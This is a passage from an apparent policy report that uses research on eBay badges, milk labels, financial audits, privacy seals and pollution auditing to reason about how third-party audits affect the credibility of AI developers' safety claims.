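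eBay changed other things at the same time. In particular, its search results began to favour top-rated sellers, which could have affected some categories more than others. Hui and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the share of badged sellers. The higher prices of sellers without a badge also have a second possible explanation. With fewer badges on display, these sellers may simply have looked less bad by comparison.

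*Market structure, reputation, and the value of quality certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus) compares near-identical listings on eBay's British site from sellers with and without the top-rated badge. The badge increased demand more in categories where few other sellers had one.

If buyers treat a missing badge as a bad sign, the advantage of having one should grow as more good sellers get it. Competition may explain the opposite result, a shrinking advantage, because badged sellers must share the buyers who look for badges with more rivals. Sales figures can therefore be a poor guide to how much buyers distrust sellers without a badge.

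### Milk without a label

Food labels can make people think less of competing products that don't carry them. American dairy farmers may give cows rBST, a synthetic hormone that increases milk production, and some producers label their milk as free of it. *Does Production Labeling Stigmatize Conventional Milk?* (Kanter, Messer and Kaiser, 2009) reports an experiment in which introducing rBST-free and organic milk made people less willing to buy conventional milk.

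According to the University of Delaware, rBST, a hormone given to cows, has no known side effects in humans, but labeling some milk as free of it made conventional milk seem inferior or tainted. If buyers were concerned about health, conventional milk lost value for a poor reason. Buyers who object to giving cows hormones had a better reason to value it less, since they learned something true from the label about how farmers produce conventional milk.

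Unlike a general mark of quality, a label that names a hazard can also teach people that the hazard exists. Some shoppers may never have heard of the hormone rBST until they saw a milk carton labeled as free of it. Their opinion of ordinary milk could then fall because they had learned about the hormone, even if they never considered why other cartons had no label. A certificate stating that auditors had tested whether a chatbot would help with biological weapons could have a similar effect on people who had never considered that a chatbot might do so.

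Kiesel, Buschena and Smith found in supermarket sales data that voluntary labels increased demand for hormone-free milk. The effect seemed to grow over time, which suggests that shoppers were not just reacting to something new. But this result concerns labelled milk, and shoppers who switch to it may think no worse of unlabelled milk.

### Which uncertified firms lose

In several of these markets, the closest competitors of a certified seller did worst. In Los Angeles, the loss was smaller for homes that were harder to compare with certified ones. On the freelance site, services near a badged one lost orders while those farther away gained them. These losses could reflect distrust or just competition for the same customers, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the data. A certificate can therefore help uncertified sellers overall even if it hurts the most direct rivals.

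The consequences of losing or lacking a certificate also depended on whether the firm had a choice. Every British company in Lennox and Pittman's sample had bought an audit the year before, and two thirds bought another, so the rest had clearly chosen to stop. Sellers on the freelance site could not choose whether to get the badge, and so few had it that lacking it meant almost nothing. Airbnb hosts had some choice, since they could apply but might not meet the required rating, and the results for them conflict.

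Good independent information protected uncertified Airbnb hosts in Los Angeles, as countersignalling theory would suggest. Guests' reviews cover what an Airbnb inspector checks, such as whether a home is clean and well equipped. Users of a chatbot have no such evidence about its hidden abilities, so a missing certificate could matter more for claims about those abilities than for a holiday home.

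### Where AI safety claims differ

An AI developer has better reasons for lacking a certificate than a British company has for lacking an audit. Accountants had long offered audits to British companies of every size, and the companies that stopped having them had been paying only a few thousand pounds. Suitable AI audits are much scarcer, so readers should infer less from a missing one than rating agencies inferred from a missing company audit.

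AI customers may also care little about the risks that safety claims cover. A guest suffers if the room is dirty, and a lender loses money if a borrower defaults. But a customer who wants help with spreadsheets loses nothing directly if the same model can help a stranger attack a power grid. That customer might stop believing an uncertified developer's safety claims and still pay for its product. Sales would then show no discount, even if the claims had lost most of their credibility.

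Insurers, regulators and large corporate customers have more reason to act on their doubts. Like the British rating agencies, they can also ask each developer whether it has an audit and, if not, why. If AI certificates produce a discount, it will probably appear first in insurance premiums, contract terms and regulators' questions.

Researchers will find it harder to measure such a discount in AI than on Airbnb. A few large companies make the most advanced models and sell them in many countries at once, so AI has no obvious equivalent of San Diego, where similar sellers carried on without the certificate. Researchers could compare countries where a certificate gets a lot of publicity with countries where few people hear of it, or follow credit-style assessments of the same developer before and after a rival's audit.

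Making audits compulsory could also change what they reveal. Lennox argues that compulsory audits hide which companies would have chosen one, and the upgrades in 2004 support this. If governments required every AI developer to have an audit, having one would no longer show that a developer welcomed scrutiny, although the findings could still be informative. The main argument for compulsory audits, which Lennox also gives, is that companies may buy too few voluntarily because people who don't pay for an audit can still benefit from it. That argument is stronger for AI than for small companies' accounts, because most of the people a dangerous model could harm are not its developer's customers.

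## Does checking some of a developer's claims make the rest more credible?

A developer with a certificate still makes many claims that no auditor has examined. Research on company accounts, where audited figures have long appeared beside unaudited statements, suggests that checking some claims could make the rest either more or less credible. Experiments also show that readers can believe unchecked statements more because they mistake them for checked ones.

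### When an audit will later expose a false claim

Managers of listed companies often forecast profits months before the accounts are ready. Nobody can audit a profit that the company has not yet made, but auditors check the actual profit later, and investors can then compare it with the forecast. According to the confirmation hypothesis, this makes the forecast more believable from the start, because the manager knows that audited results will confirm or contradict it.

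A manager who expects a profit of 100 might forecast 120. If the auditors are strict, the accounts will show 100 and reveal that the forecast was wrong. If they are lax, the manager can count some of next year's sales early and report 120, so the false forecast appears to come true. Strict auditing therefore makes a false forecast more likely to be exposed. As with the penalties discussed in the section "When should a missing certificate lower belief in a claim?", a high enough chance of exposure can deter the manager from lying, even though no auditor checks the forecast.

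Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, tested whether auditing a company's financial reports makes its unaudited forecasts more credible. They used audit fees as a measure of how thoroughly auditors check a company. Companies that committed to higher fees issued forecasts that were more frequent, specific, timely and accurate. Investors also reacted more strongly to these forecasts.

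Higher fees may not have caused the better forecasts, because a company with open and careful managers might both forecast more and pay for a more thorough audit. Ball and colleagues describe companies as committing to more auditing when their managers forecast more. To find out whether auditing itself matters, researchers need a case in which companies got a stricter auditor without choosing one.

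The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 came close to this. Andersen, one of the largest American accounting firms, had audited Enron and WorldCom, both at the centre of huge accounting scandals. Its remaining clients had to find new auditors, and earlier research suggests the new auditors were stricter. They were about four times as likely to reveal a fraud dating from 2001 or 2002 at a former Andersen client as at other companies.

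In *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2017) compared former Andersen clients with companies that had used other auditors, one year before and one year after the Andersen clients switched auditors. Both groups issued more forecasts over this period, but the increase was larger among the former Andersen clients, by 13.0% of the average number of forecasts in the sample.

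The forecasts also became more precise. Frankel and colleagues gave 4 points for a single figure, 3 for a range, 2 for a statement such as "at least 50 cents a share", 1 for a forecast in words and 0 for no forecast. On this scale, the former Andersen clients gained 0.154 points more than the others, or 14.1% of the average. Some of that gain comes from companies that began to forecast, because no forecast scores 0.

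After the switch, the share prices of former Andersen clients also moved more when a forecast differed from what analysts expected, compared with the change at other companies. The former clients released bad news earlier, too. The stronger price reaction is the closest evidence in these data of a rise in credibility, but it doesn't necessarily mean that investors became more trusting of the same statements, because the forecasts themselves may have become more honest.

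The increase in forecasts came mainly from companies older than the median. Frankel and colleagues had expected this, because older companies tended to have been with Andersen longer and would have found it costly to leave, so the forced switch changed more for them. The price reaction was also stronger among older companies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Former Andersen clients had another reason to talk to investors more, to distance themselves from the scandal. Frankel and colleagues point out that Enron's troubles became public in October 2001, before most clients switched, so disclosures in the year before the switch should already reflect some of that reaction. They also found no sign that lawsuit risk rose more for the former clients than for other companies. In the published version, Frankel and colleagues (2021) add that the clients whose financial reporting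 improved most also increased their disclosure most, which a general wish to reassure investors would not explain so easily.

The evidence that the carry-over of credibility is justified is therefore fairly good, but it concerns claims that can soon be checked against audited results. Investors can compare a forecast of next year's profit with the actual figure, in the same units, within months. Ball and colleagues warn that the effect is probably weaker for statements that the accounts cannot confirm so directly, especially non-financial ones.

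Some statements by AI developers resemble profit forecasts in that an auditor can check them later. A company might promise to run a particular test before its next release, or predict how the next model will score on a test that an auditor will run. If the company knows that the auditor will check, it has a reason to be honest now. But if it says that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, an audit of its cybersecurity will never reveal whether that was true.

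### Why less honest companies may want a certificate

*Certification vs. Credibility in the Presence of Soft Information* (Bertomeu and Marinovic, 2012) models a manager who wants to sell a company for as much as possible. The company's value is the sum of a part that an outside party can certify for a fee, such as physical assets, and a part that nobody can certify, such as customer satisfaction. Nobody later checks the manager's claims about the second part.

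The manager knows the value of both parts. Some managers must tell the truth, perhaps because of their ethics or their company's strict internal controls. The others can claim anything about a part that hasn't been certified. Buyers know what share of managers is truthful but not which ones, and they pay what they expect the company to be worth.

In this example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 managers must be truthful. Values are relative to the average company. The verifiable part is equally likely to be any value from −10 to 10. A certificate costs 5. The unverifiable part is equally likely to be 28 (good news) or −28 (bad news). The two parts are unrelated to each other and to the manager's honesty.

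Thirty of the truthful managers have bad news. When the verifiable part is worth 8, such a manager reports a total of −20, and buyers believe it because a liar would have claimed more. A certificate would cost the manager 5 without making the report more believable, so none of the thirty buys one.

The other 30 truthful managers have good news, and all 40 untruthful managers claim to have it. Buyers cannot tell these 70 companies apart, so they value the unverifiable part of each at the group's average of 12 instead of the 28 that the managers claim.

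A manager who certifies a verifiable part worth h then receives h + 12, or h + 7 after the fee. If the manager certifies nothing, buyers infer that the verifiable part is below zero, worth −5 on average, and pay 7. Certifying therefore earns the manager more whenever the verifiable part is above zero, as it is for half of the 70 managers.

| Managers | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with good news | 15 | 15 |
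| Truthful, with bad news | 0 | 30 |
| Untruthful | 20 | 20 |
| Share who are truthful | 43% | 69% |

Half of the untruthful managers get a certificate, compared with a quarter of the truthful ones. Untruthful managers always make the kind of claim that buyers doubt, so they have more use for a certificate that reduces the doubt. Bertomeu and Marinovic conclude that misreporting is more common among certified companies. In an interview with Chipman (2016), Marinovic advised people to be more wary of unverifiable information from a company that provides a lot of verified information.

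This advice is easy to misread, because in this example a certificate does not change how credible a favourable claim is. The uncertified group looks more honest because it includes 30 managers who admitted to bad news. Among uncertified managers who claim good news, 15 of 35 (43%) are truthful, the same share as in the certified group. Half of the 20 untruthful managers in each group happen to have good news as well, so the claim is true for 25 of the 35 who make it. A favourable claim therefore deserves 71% credibility with or without a certificate.

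The certificate misleads readers only if they treat it as evidence of honesty. A reader who thought certified managers were as honest as managers in general would give the claim an 80% chance of being true, while one who thought only honest managers get certificates would believe it completely.

A certificate can still be evidence that a company is better, even though managers of certified companies are less honest on average. The unverifiable part is good at 25 of the 35 certified companies but only 25 of the 65 uncertified ones.

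Unraveling can also stop in the model because truthful managers with bad unverifiable news would gain nothing from a certificate, even a free one, since buyers already believe them. Bertomeu and Marinovic find that there may be no certification at all if managers are credible enough and buyers would not take a certificate as good news about the unverifiable part.

In a later version, *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information* (2015), which *The Accounting Review* published in 2016, Bertomeu and Marinovic repeat their main result that misreporting is more likely when a company issues unverified information together with verified information. They also find that combining the two in one figure makes the whole figure unverified. For example, if an AI developer averaged its audited cybersecurity results and its unaudited biology results into a single safety score, it could raise the score by exaggerating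 the biology results, and readers would lose the benefit of the audit.

Some of the model's assumptions rule out the possibility that checked claims make unchecked ones more credible. It assumes that the verifiable and unverifiable parts are independent, so a high value for one is no evidence about the other. A company's safety tests, however, may share staff, methods and management. Bertomeu and Marinovic also acknowledge that their model covers a single period, and that managers who cared about their future reputation would behave differently.

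AI audits can also differ from certification in the model, where a certificate reveals the value of the verifiable part but does not test anything the manager has already said about it. Auditors of an AI developer could compare their findings with the developer's earlier statements. If the developer made those statements without knowing that anyone would check them, a match is evidence of honesty, which makes its other claims more credible. If it knew in advance which statements the auditor would check, it had a reason to be careful with those but no extra reason to be careful with the rest.

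In 2012 Bertomeu and Marinovic knew of no empirical tests of many of the model's predictions. The Andersen study does not settle the matter, because those companies were required to have an audit and did not choose one to make up for a lack of trust. The two accounts therefore apply to different situations. If an audit makes a lie more likely to be discovered, people should believe a company's unchecked claims more. They may have no reason to do so if the company bought the audit to reassure them and chose its subject.

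### Readers who think an auditor checked everything

Readers can also find unaudited claims more credible because they lose track of what the auditor examined. The accounting researcher Frank Hodge showed this in an experiment in which investors read a company's audited financial statements and an optimistic, unaudited letter from management to shareholders. Some read them on a website with links between the two, and others read them on paper.

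The website's readers more often mistook unaudited information for audited information, and they judged the unaudited information more credible. People who found it more credible also expected the company to earn more. These effects were weaker when the material had a label showing which parts were audited.

The two groups differed in more than the links, since one read from a screen and the other from paper. But some investors misclassified the information, which is direct evidence that they were confused, and the effect of the label suggests that this confusion caused part of the extra credibility. In AI developers' long web pages and model documentation, an outside tester's findings can appear a paragraph away from the company's own, so readers could easily make the same mistake.

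Professionals can show a similar effect. Companies must have their financial figures audited, but outside checks of their reporting on the environment or their workers, known as sustainability assurance, are often voluntary. In *Integrated Reporting and Assurance of Sustainability Information*, Reimsbach, Hahn and Gürtürk gave professional investors financial and sustainability information about a company. They varied whether it came in one report or two, and whether the sustainability information had been assured.

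Reimsbach and colleagues found that investors rated a company's sustainability performance higher when unassured sustainability information appeared in the same report as the audited finances. Investors also gave the information more weight and judged the company a better investment. They did not take in more of the information when the reports were combined, so better recall does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to a halo effect, in which the audit of the finances made the unaudited material look better too.

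In this case, carry-over also made an audit less beneficial. Assuring the sustainability information improved investors' judgements, but by less when that information was in the combined report. If the same happened in AI, a developer with one prominent audit would have less reason to pay for others, because its unchecked claims would already have gained some credibility from the first.

Assurance of sustainability reports is often partial. *Too Good To Be True* (Baier, Göttsche and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of 61 assurance statements, 87% of which did not cover the company's whole report. Companies can choose which topics the assurer examines, and they don't have to choose the ones that matter most to readers.

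Baier and colleagues tested how readers respond to this practice. They varied how many of the important topics the assurer had examined and how the company showed this. Some participants could learn this only from the text of the assurance statement, while others saw marks beside the examined topics throughout the report.

Readers found the report more credible when the assurer had examined more topics, but adding the marks reversed this pattern. Baier and colleagues think readers took the many visible marks as an attempt to mislead them. They advise companies not to make the marks more prominent and to have only the most important topics assured.

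That advice may help a company look credible, but it does not help readers know which claims to believe. Baier and colleagues measured the credibility of the report, whereas Hodge also measured whether people could tell audited from unaudited information. A label can help people tell the two apart and still make the company look worse. For AI safety claims, the better design shows readers the limits of an audit, even if some of them become suspicious of the whole document.

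Readers may know that a check was limited and still not adjust their confidence enough. *Managing Expectations* (2025) reports an experiment that compared MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, with experienced auditors. Participants saw sustainability information with either "reasonable" assurance, which requires more work by the assurer, or "limited" assurance. The students could tell the two apart, but they adjusted their confidence too little compared with the auditors. Readers of an AI audit might likewise understand that it covered only cybersecurity and still let it influence their view of the developer's other claims.

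Some evidence suggests that experienced audiences resist treating unchecked claims as more credible because others have been checked. *The Mix of Soft and Hard Information in ESG Reports* examines companies' environmental, social and governance reports. Companies that gave more hard information won more awards from third parties and faced less shareholder activism, but giving more soft information was not associated with these benefits. These correlations do not show how people would react to an unchecked statement beside a checked one.

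### Does a certificate help the company's other statements?

Marschlich and Hurtado (2025) came close to measuring carry-over directly in *The effect of third-party certifications on corporate social responsibility communication authenticity*. They used the B Corp certificate, which the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that reach a required score for their social and environmental practices and pass its verification. All 184 participants read about the certificate and then read a short description of Actively, an invented sportswear brand. The description included the fact that Actively was a certified B Corp for 89 participants, chosen at random, and left it out for the other 95.

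Everyone then read the same text about the brand's mission and values. Participants who had read about the certificate rated the text about 0.6 points more credible on a seven-point scale, or half the typical spread between people, and about 0.5 points more authentic. Part of the effect came from lower scepticism about whether the company was socially responsible.

The text was the same for both groups, so the certificate must have caused the difference. It is less clear that the text counted as unchecked, because B Lab assesses a company's social and environmental practices as a whole, and statements about mission and values usually describe those practices. The closest AI equivalent would be a certificate for a developer's overall safety management, followed by a general statement about its commitment to safety. An audit of cybersecurity followed by a claim about biology would be a much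 harder test of whether credibility carries over from checked claims to unchecked ones.

Marschlich and Hurtado recruited the participants through a university laboratory, so most were young and three quarters were women. A certificate might also matter less for a company that people already know.

Marketing research has found that certifying some of a brand's products can help or hurt the rest. The certificate improves the brand's image, which helps the uncertified products. But the certified product raises the standard that customers apply to the others. Customers may also find partial certification inconsistent and suspect that the brand's concern for quality or the environment is just for show.

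That suspicion depends on who seems to have chosen which products get the label. It was a significant problem with organic labels, where customers think the brand can influence the choice. It was weaker with marks from consumer testing organisations, which decide for themselves what to test and how to rate it. The brand's uncertified products also benefited more from these marks, so they fared worse overall when the label was organic.

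Customers are right to care who chooses which products get certified, because a brand will probably pick those most likely to pass. A pass is then weak evidence about the brand's other products. It is better evidence about the whole range when an outsider chooses.

### A cybersecurity audit and a claim about biology

The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that claims that its new model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks and that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. An independent auditor confirms the first claim, but nobody examines the second.

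How much more believable the biology claim becomes depends on what the two claims have in common. Suppose 1,000 developers make both claims, and 600 of them are careful and 400 careless. Each claim has a 90% chance of being true if the developer is careful and a 30% chance if the developer is careless. The claims are otherwise unrelated.

| Which claims are true | Careful developers | Careless developers | All |
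|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 486 | 36 | 522 |
| Only cybersecurity | 54 | 84 | 138 |
| Only biology | 54 | 84 | 138 |
| Neither | 6 | 196 | 202 |

Before any audit, the biology claim has a 66% chance of being true, since it is true for 660 of the 1,000 developers. If a regulator orders a cybersecurity audit and the developer passes, that developer is one of the 660 whose cybersecurity claim is true. The biology claim is true for 522 of these, so its credibility should rise to 79%. If the developer fails, the biology claim's credibility should fall to 41%.

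The result changes if the developer already knows which of its claims are true and chooses which one to submit. A developer then passes if at least one of its claims is true, which is the case for 798 developers. The unsubmitted claim is true for only 522 of them, or 65%. The justified carry-over therefore falls from 13 points to slightly below zero, even though the audit is just as rigorous and the auditor makes no mistakes.

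Real developers know less than this about their own models, and they may choose cybersecurity for innocent reasons, such as auditors being easier to find. The audit would then justify a change in confidence in the unaudited claims somewhere between the two results. Readers can narrow the range if they know who chose what to audit and whether the auditor would have published a failing result.

The calculation also assumes that carefulness affects both claims equally, which may be wrong. Testing a model's ability to break into computers requires different experts from testing its knowledge of pathogens. Auditors can let a model attack a test network, but they cannot let it help someone make a real weapon, so biology tests have to be more indirect. A developer could be good at one kind of testing and poor at the other. If skill at the two were unrelated, the credibility of the biology claim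 should stay at 66% whatever the audit found.

Checking one claim gives more reason to believe another when the auditor examines something that both claims rely on. If the developer says that a filter blocks dangerous requests about both cybersecurity and biology, testing it on cybersecurity requests gives some evidence about how it handles biology requests, though it may recognise one kind better than the other. The auditor could also check whether the developer reported all its cybersecurity tests, including those with bad results, and whether the same staff report its biology tests under the same rules. If both are true, that would support the biology claim more than another successful cybersecurity test would.

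A credible prospect of a later check would also help. Suppose the developer had to keep its biology test records, and an auditor would later check a random selection of its claims and publish the results. The developer would then risk exposure if it exaggerated, as a manager does when exaggerating a forecast of profits that an auditor will later examine. Readers would have more reason to believe the biology claim even before anyone checked it, provided that exposure would harm the developer more than exaggerating would benefit it.

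## What if the certifier is lax or little known?

A developer should lose no credibility for lacking a certificate that careless developers get as often as careful ones. If careless developers get it more often, not having it should raise a developer's credibility. In the first example in the section "When should a missing certificate lower belief in a claim?", the certifier approved few careless developers. The table below keeps the same 60 careful and 40 careless developers, whose claims have 60% credibility before any certificates exist, but makes the certifier less selective.

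| Who gets the certificate | Credibility of a certified claim | Credibility of an uncertified claim | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of careful and 70% of careless developers | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 60% of careful and 80% of careless developers | 53% | 75% | −15 points |
| 90% of careful and 70% of careless developers | 66% | 33% | 27 points |

In the second row, 36 careful and 32 careless developers have certificates, and 24 careful and 8 careless ones don't. The uncertified developers are more likely to be careful, so a reader would be wrong to trust them less than the certified ones.

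A missing certificate can still be a bad sign when the certifier is lax, as in the last row. Most careless developers get this certificate, so it raises a claim's credibility by only 6 points. But nearly every careful developer gets it too, so the few developers without it are mostly careless.

Careless developers may well be more eager to get an easy certificate. A developer with a good reputation gains little from one, while a dubious developer has more doubts to overcome, like the untruthful managers in Bertomeu and Marinovic's model. If a certifier rejects few applicants, who holds its certificate depends mostly on who applies.

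### A seal that attracted dubious websites

This seems to have happened with TRUSTe, which awarded privacy seals to websites. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared the seal's holders with other popular websites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each sign-up form it found a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed programs from the sites on virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Edelman discloses being on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

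SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the 924 sites with the seal (50 sites) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for each site's traffic and type. It also remained among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones, the same kind of reversal as in the second row of the table. Because hardly any sites had the seal, a visitor who noticed that a site lacked one should have lowered their estimate of its risk by only about 0.005 percentage points.

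TRUSTe tended to rely on applicants' own assessments of their practices. Its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or stop sites from bundling advertising software with downloads. Members paid up to $7,999 a year, and Edelman (2006) pointed out that certifiers paid this way earn a fee for each certificate but nothing for rejecting an applicant. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

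TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe acknowledged that its own programme would err towards calling sites trustworthy.

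A certifier that rejects 12% of applicants can still end up with too many dubious members if dubious sites are more likely to apply. TRUSTe's better point was that one of the four sites Edelman had named as untrustworthy members was never a member and appeared on its customer list by mistake. Edelman had used that list to identify certified sites, so there could have been other errors. But about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites would have to have been listed by mistake to erase the difference.

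The two sides also disagreed about what the seal should mean. A site could follow TRUSTe's privacy rules and still send visitors excessive email. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman expects most users to side with SiteAdvisor when it disagrees with TRUSTe about a site. TRUSTe may therefore have applied its standard correctly while its seal misled visitors about what mattered to them, which would be an example of the expectations gap mentioned in the first section.

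A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, accepted only sites that belonged to a local Better Business Bureau and handled complaints satisfactorily. SiteAdvisor rated 3 of the 287 BBBOnLine sites untrustworthy (1.0%). This was a lower rate than for other sites, but among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated rate was higher for BBBOnLine sites. Neither difference was statistically significant. The data therefore don't clearly show that BBBOnLine sites were worse than others, but they are also weak evidence that the seal identified better sites.

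BBBOnLine was slow to process applications and had issued only 631 privacy certificates, so the lack of one indicated almost nothing about a website. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

### When the audited company picks and pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to a more lenient one if it dislikes the results, so auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason to go easy on them. In a two-year trial with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when this incentive is removed (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

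Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions in three seasons and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

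Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the trial's 473 plants to a reformed system and left the others in the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
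| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. For particles in the air, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

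Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings in the old system were within the limit, compared with 85% of the auditors' readings. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

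These figures allow a rough estimate of how credible a pass was. If auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit, a pass was correct about 66% of the time in the old system and about 92% of the time in the reformed one. In both systems, a failure was strong evidence of pollution. The old system was therefore lax but did not produce a reversal. It resembled the last row of the first table, where passes were so common that they meant little, but the lack of one was a bad sign.

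Like Arthur Andersen's former clients, plants in the reformed system changed their behavior when they faced stricter auditors, and their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The reduction was mostly in water pollution. It was also mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Capping a few extremely high readings in the old system reduced the estimated fall in pollution to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

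Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution levels when the payments for accuracy began, which suggests the payments helped. But that comparison is between two years, not between randomly chosen groups.

If a similar reform worked for AI audits, the lack of a certificate would count more against a developer's claim. Suppose developers can choose a lenient auditor, and 60% of careful and 60% of careless developers get a certificate. An uncertified claim then keeps its initial credibility of 60%. If independently assigned auditors certified only 10% of careless developers but still 60% of careful ones, an uncertified claim's credibility should fall to 40%, because careless developers would make up more of the uncertified group.

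Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. The engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, typically ten days after the auditor did. To repeat an AI audit, a second team would need the same version of the model and similar access, which the section "What can outsiders infer from today's audits of AI developers?" discusses.

### Trust in a certifier and its accuracy

Listeners rarely know how many careless developers hold a certificate, so their reaction to a missing one depends on what they believe about the certifier. Suppose they think 80% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones are certified, when the real figures are 60% and 80%. They will give an uncertified claim a 25% chance of being true, when the correct figure is 75%. If the certifier is strict but unknown, listeners may instead trust uncertified claims too much. For example, if the real figures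 are 80% and 10%, an uncertified claim has a 25% chance of being true, but listeners who ignore the certificate will leave their estimate at 60%.

A lax certifier can keep the public's trust for years. Edelman suggests that some users judge a seal by the sites that had it in the past, so honest early members make the seal valuable to dubious later ones. TRUSTe's history fits this account. The share of its members that SiteAdvisor later rated untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

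Users can also keep trusting a worthless seal without learning that it is worthless. Edelman notes that companies can test a seal's effect by showing it to only some visitors, and that hundreds of companies renewed their seals each year. They presumably found that the seals attracted customers, but that doesn't show the seals were accurate.

People may care more about which organisation is behind a label than about how it checks products. *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship, and Consumers’ Ecolabel Use* (Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust, 2016) analysed a survey of 1,278 UK consumers. Respondents rated how far they trusted government, environmental groups and private companies to give them credible information about climate change, and said whether each of five environmental labels would influence what they bought.

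People who trusted government more were more likely to say they would use the government's two labels, even though outside auditors certified products for only one. Darnall and colleagues conclude that certification matters little to people who trust a label's sponsor.

They also conclude that certification can help a sponsor that people distrust. Two of the labels came from business associations. People who distrusted business were more likely to favour the Soil Association's organic label, which involves an independent audit, but not measurably more likely to favour the Mobius Loop, a recycling symbol that companies can use without permission.

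The evidence for this contrast is thin. With each step up a five-point scale of trust in business, the odds that someone would use the label fell by 19% for the organic label and 12% for the recycling symbol. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger between the two government labels, where Darnall and colleagues see no effect of certification. With each step up in trust in government, the odds rose by 58% for the certified label and 31% for the other.

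People who distrusted business also favoured the government labels about as much as the organic one, so they may have been keener on environmental labels in general. Buyers may also value organic food for their own health, a benefit that recycled packaging lacks. The survey makes it plausible that an outside check helps a distrusted sponsor most, but does not establish it.

Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked more directly who should certify AI. They recruited a sample of 404 people that matched the United Kingdom's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read about eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing and analysing medical scans. Each participant rated one kind of certifier, from 1 (very much disapprove) to 7 (very much approve). All read that the certifier would test the AI against the same international standards.

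| Who would certify the AI | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

Government scored significantly higher than commercial auditors and companies certifying themselves, but not significantly higher than non-governmental organisations. Its lead over auditors and self-certifying companies was clear for health and safety uses but not for social and financial ones. The preference for government is more striking because Blösser and Weihrauch chose the United Kingdom partly for its low trust in government.

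Participants approved of a commercial auditor no more than of a company certifying itself, even though only the auditor is an outsider. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference, or may have assumed that a company certifying itself had an internal ethics board. Alternatively, people may distrust anyone who makes money from certification.

If the public sees so little difference, a developer without a commercial audit may lose little credibility with ordinary users, however rigorous its rivals' audits are. It might lose more by lacking a government certificate, even if the government's tests were weaker. Both points are inferences, because participants rated their approval of certifiers, not their belief in a developer's claims. They are consistent with Wischnewski and colleagues' finding that people who trusted the institution behind a seal also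 trusted the AI system more.

These ratings are not evidence about accuracy. An insurer trying to decide how much a missing certificate matters would learn more by repeating some of the certifier's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, than by asking the public whom it trusts.

### Many labels of unknown strictness

*Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011) models what happens when buyers know that a label exists but not how demanding it is. In its simplest example, product quality and the label's standard are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows both numbers, and buyers know neither. Without any labels, buyers would estimate every product's quality at 0.5.

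If every product that meets the standard has the label, buyers who don't know how strict the standard is should rate labelled products at 0.67 and unlabelled ones at 0.33. If they knew the standard, the ratings would average 0.75 and 0.25. Not knowing the standard makes a missing label less damaging, because buyers suspect that the standard was hard to meet. They also rate labelled products lower, because they suspect that it was easy.

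Harbaugh and colleagues call the first suspicion the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. The effect is strongest for sellers with bad reputations. If a developer known for carelessness displays an unfamiliar safety seal, readers might mainly conclude that the seal is easy to get, even if the developer improved to earn it.

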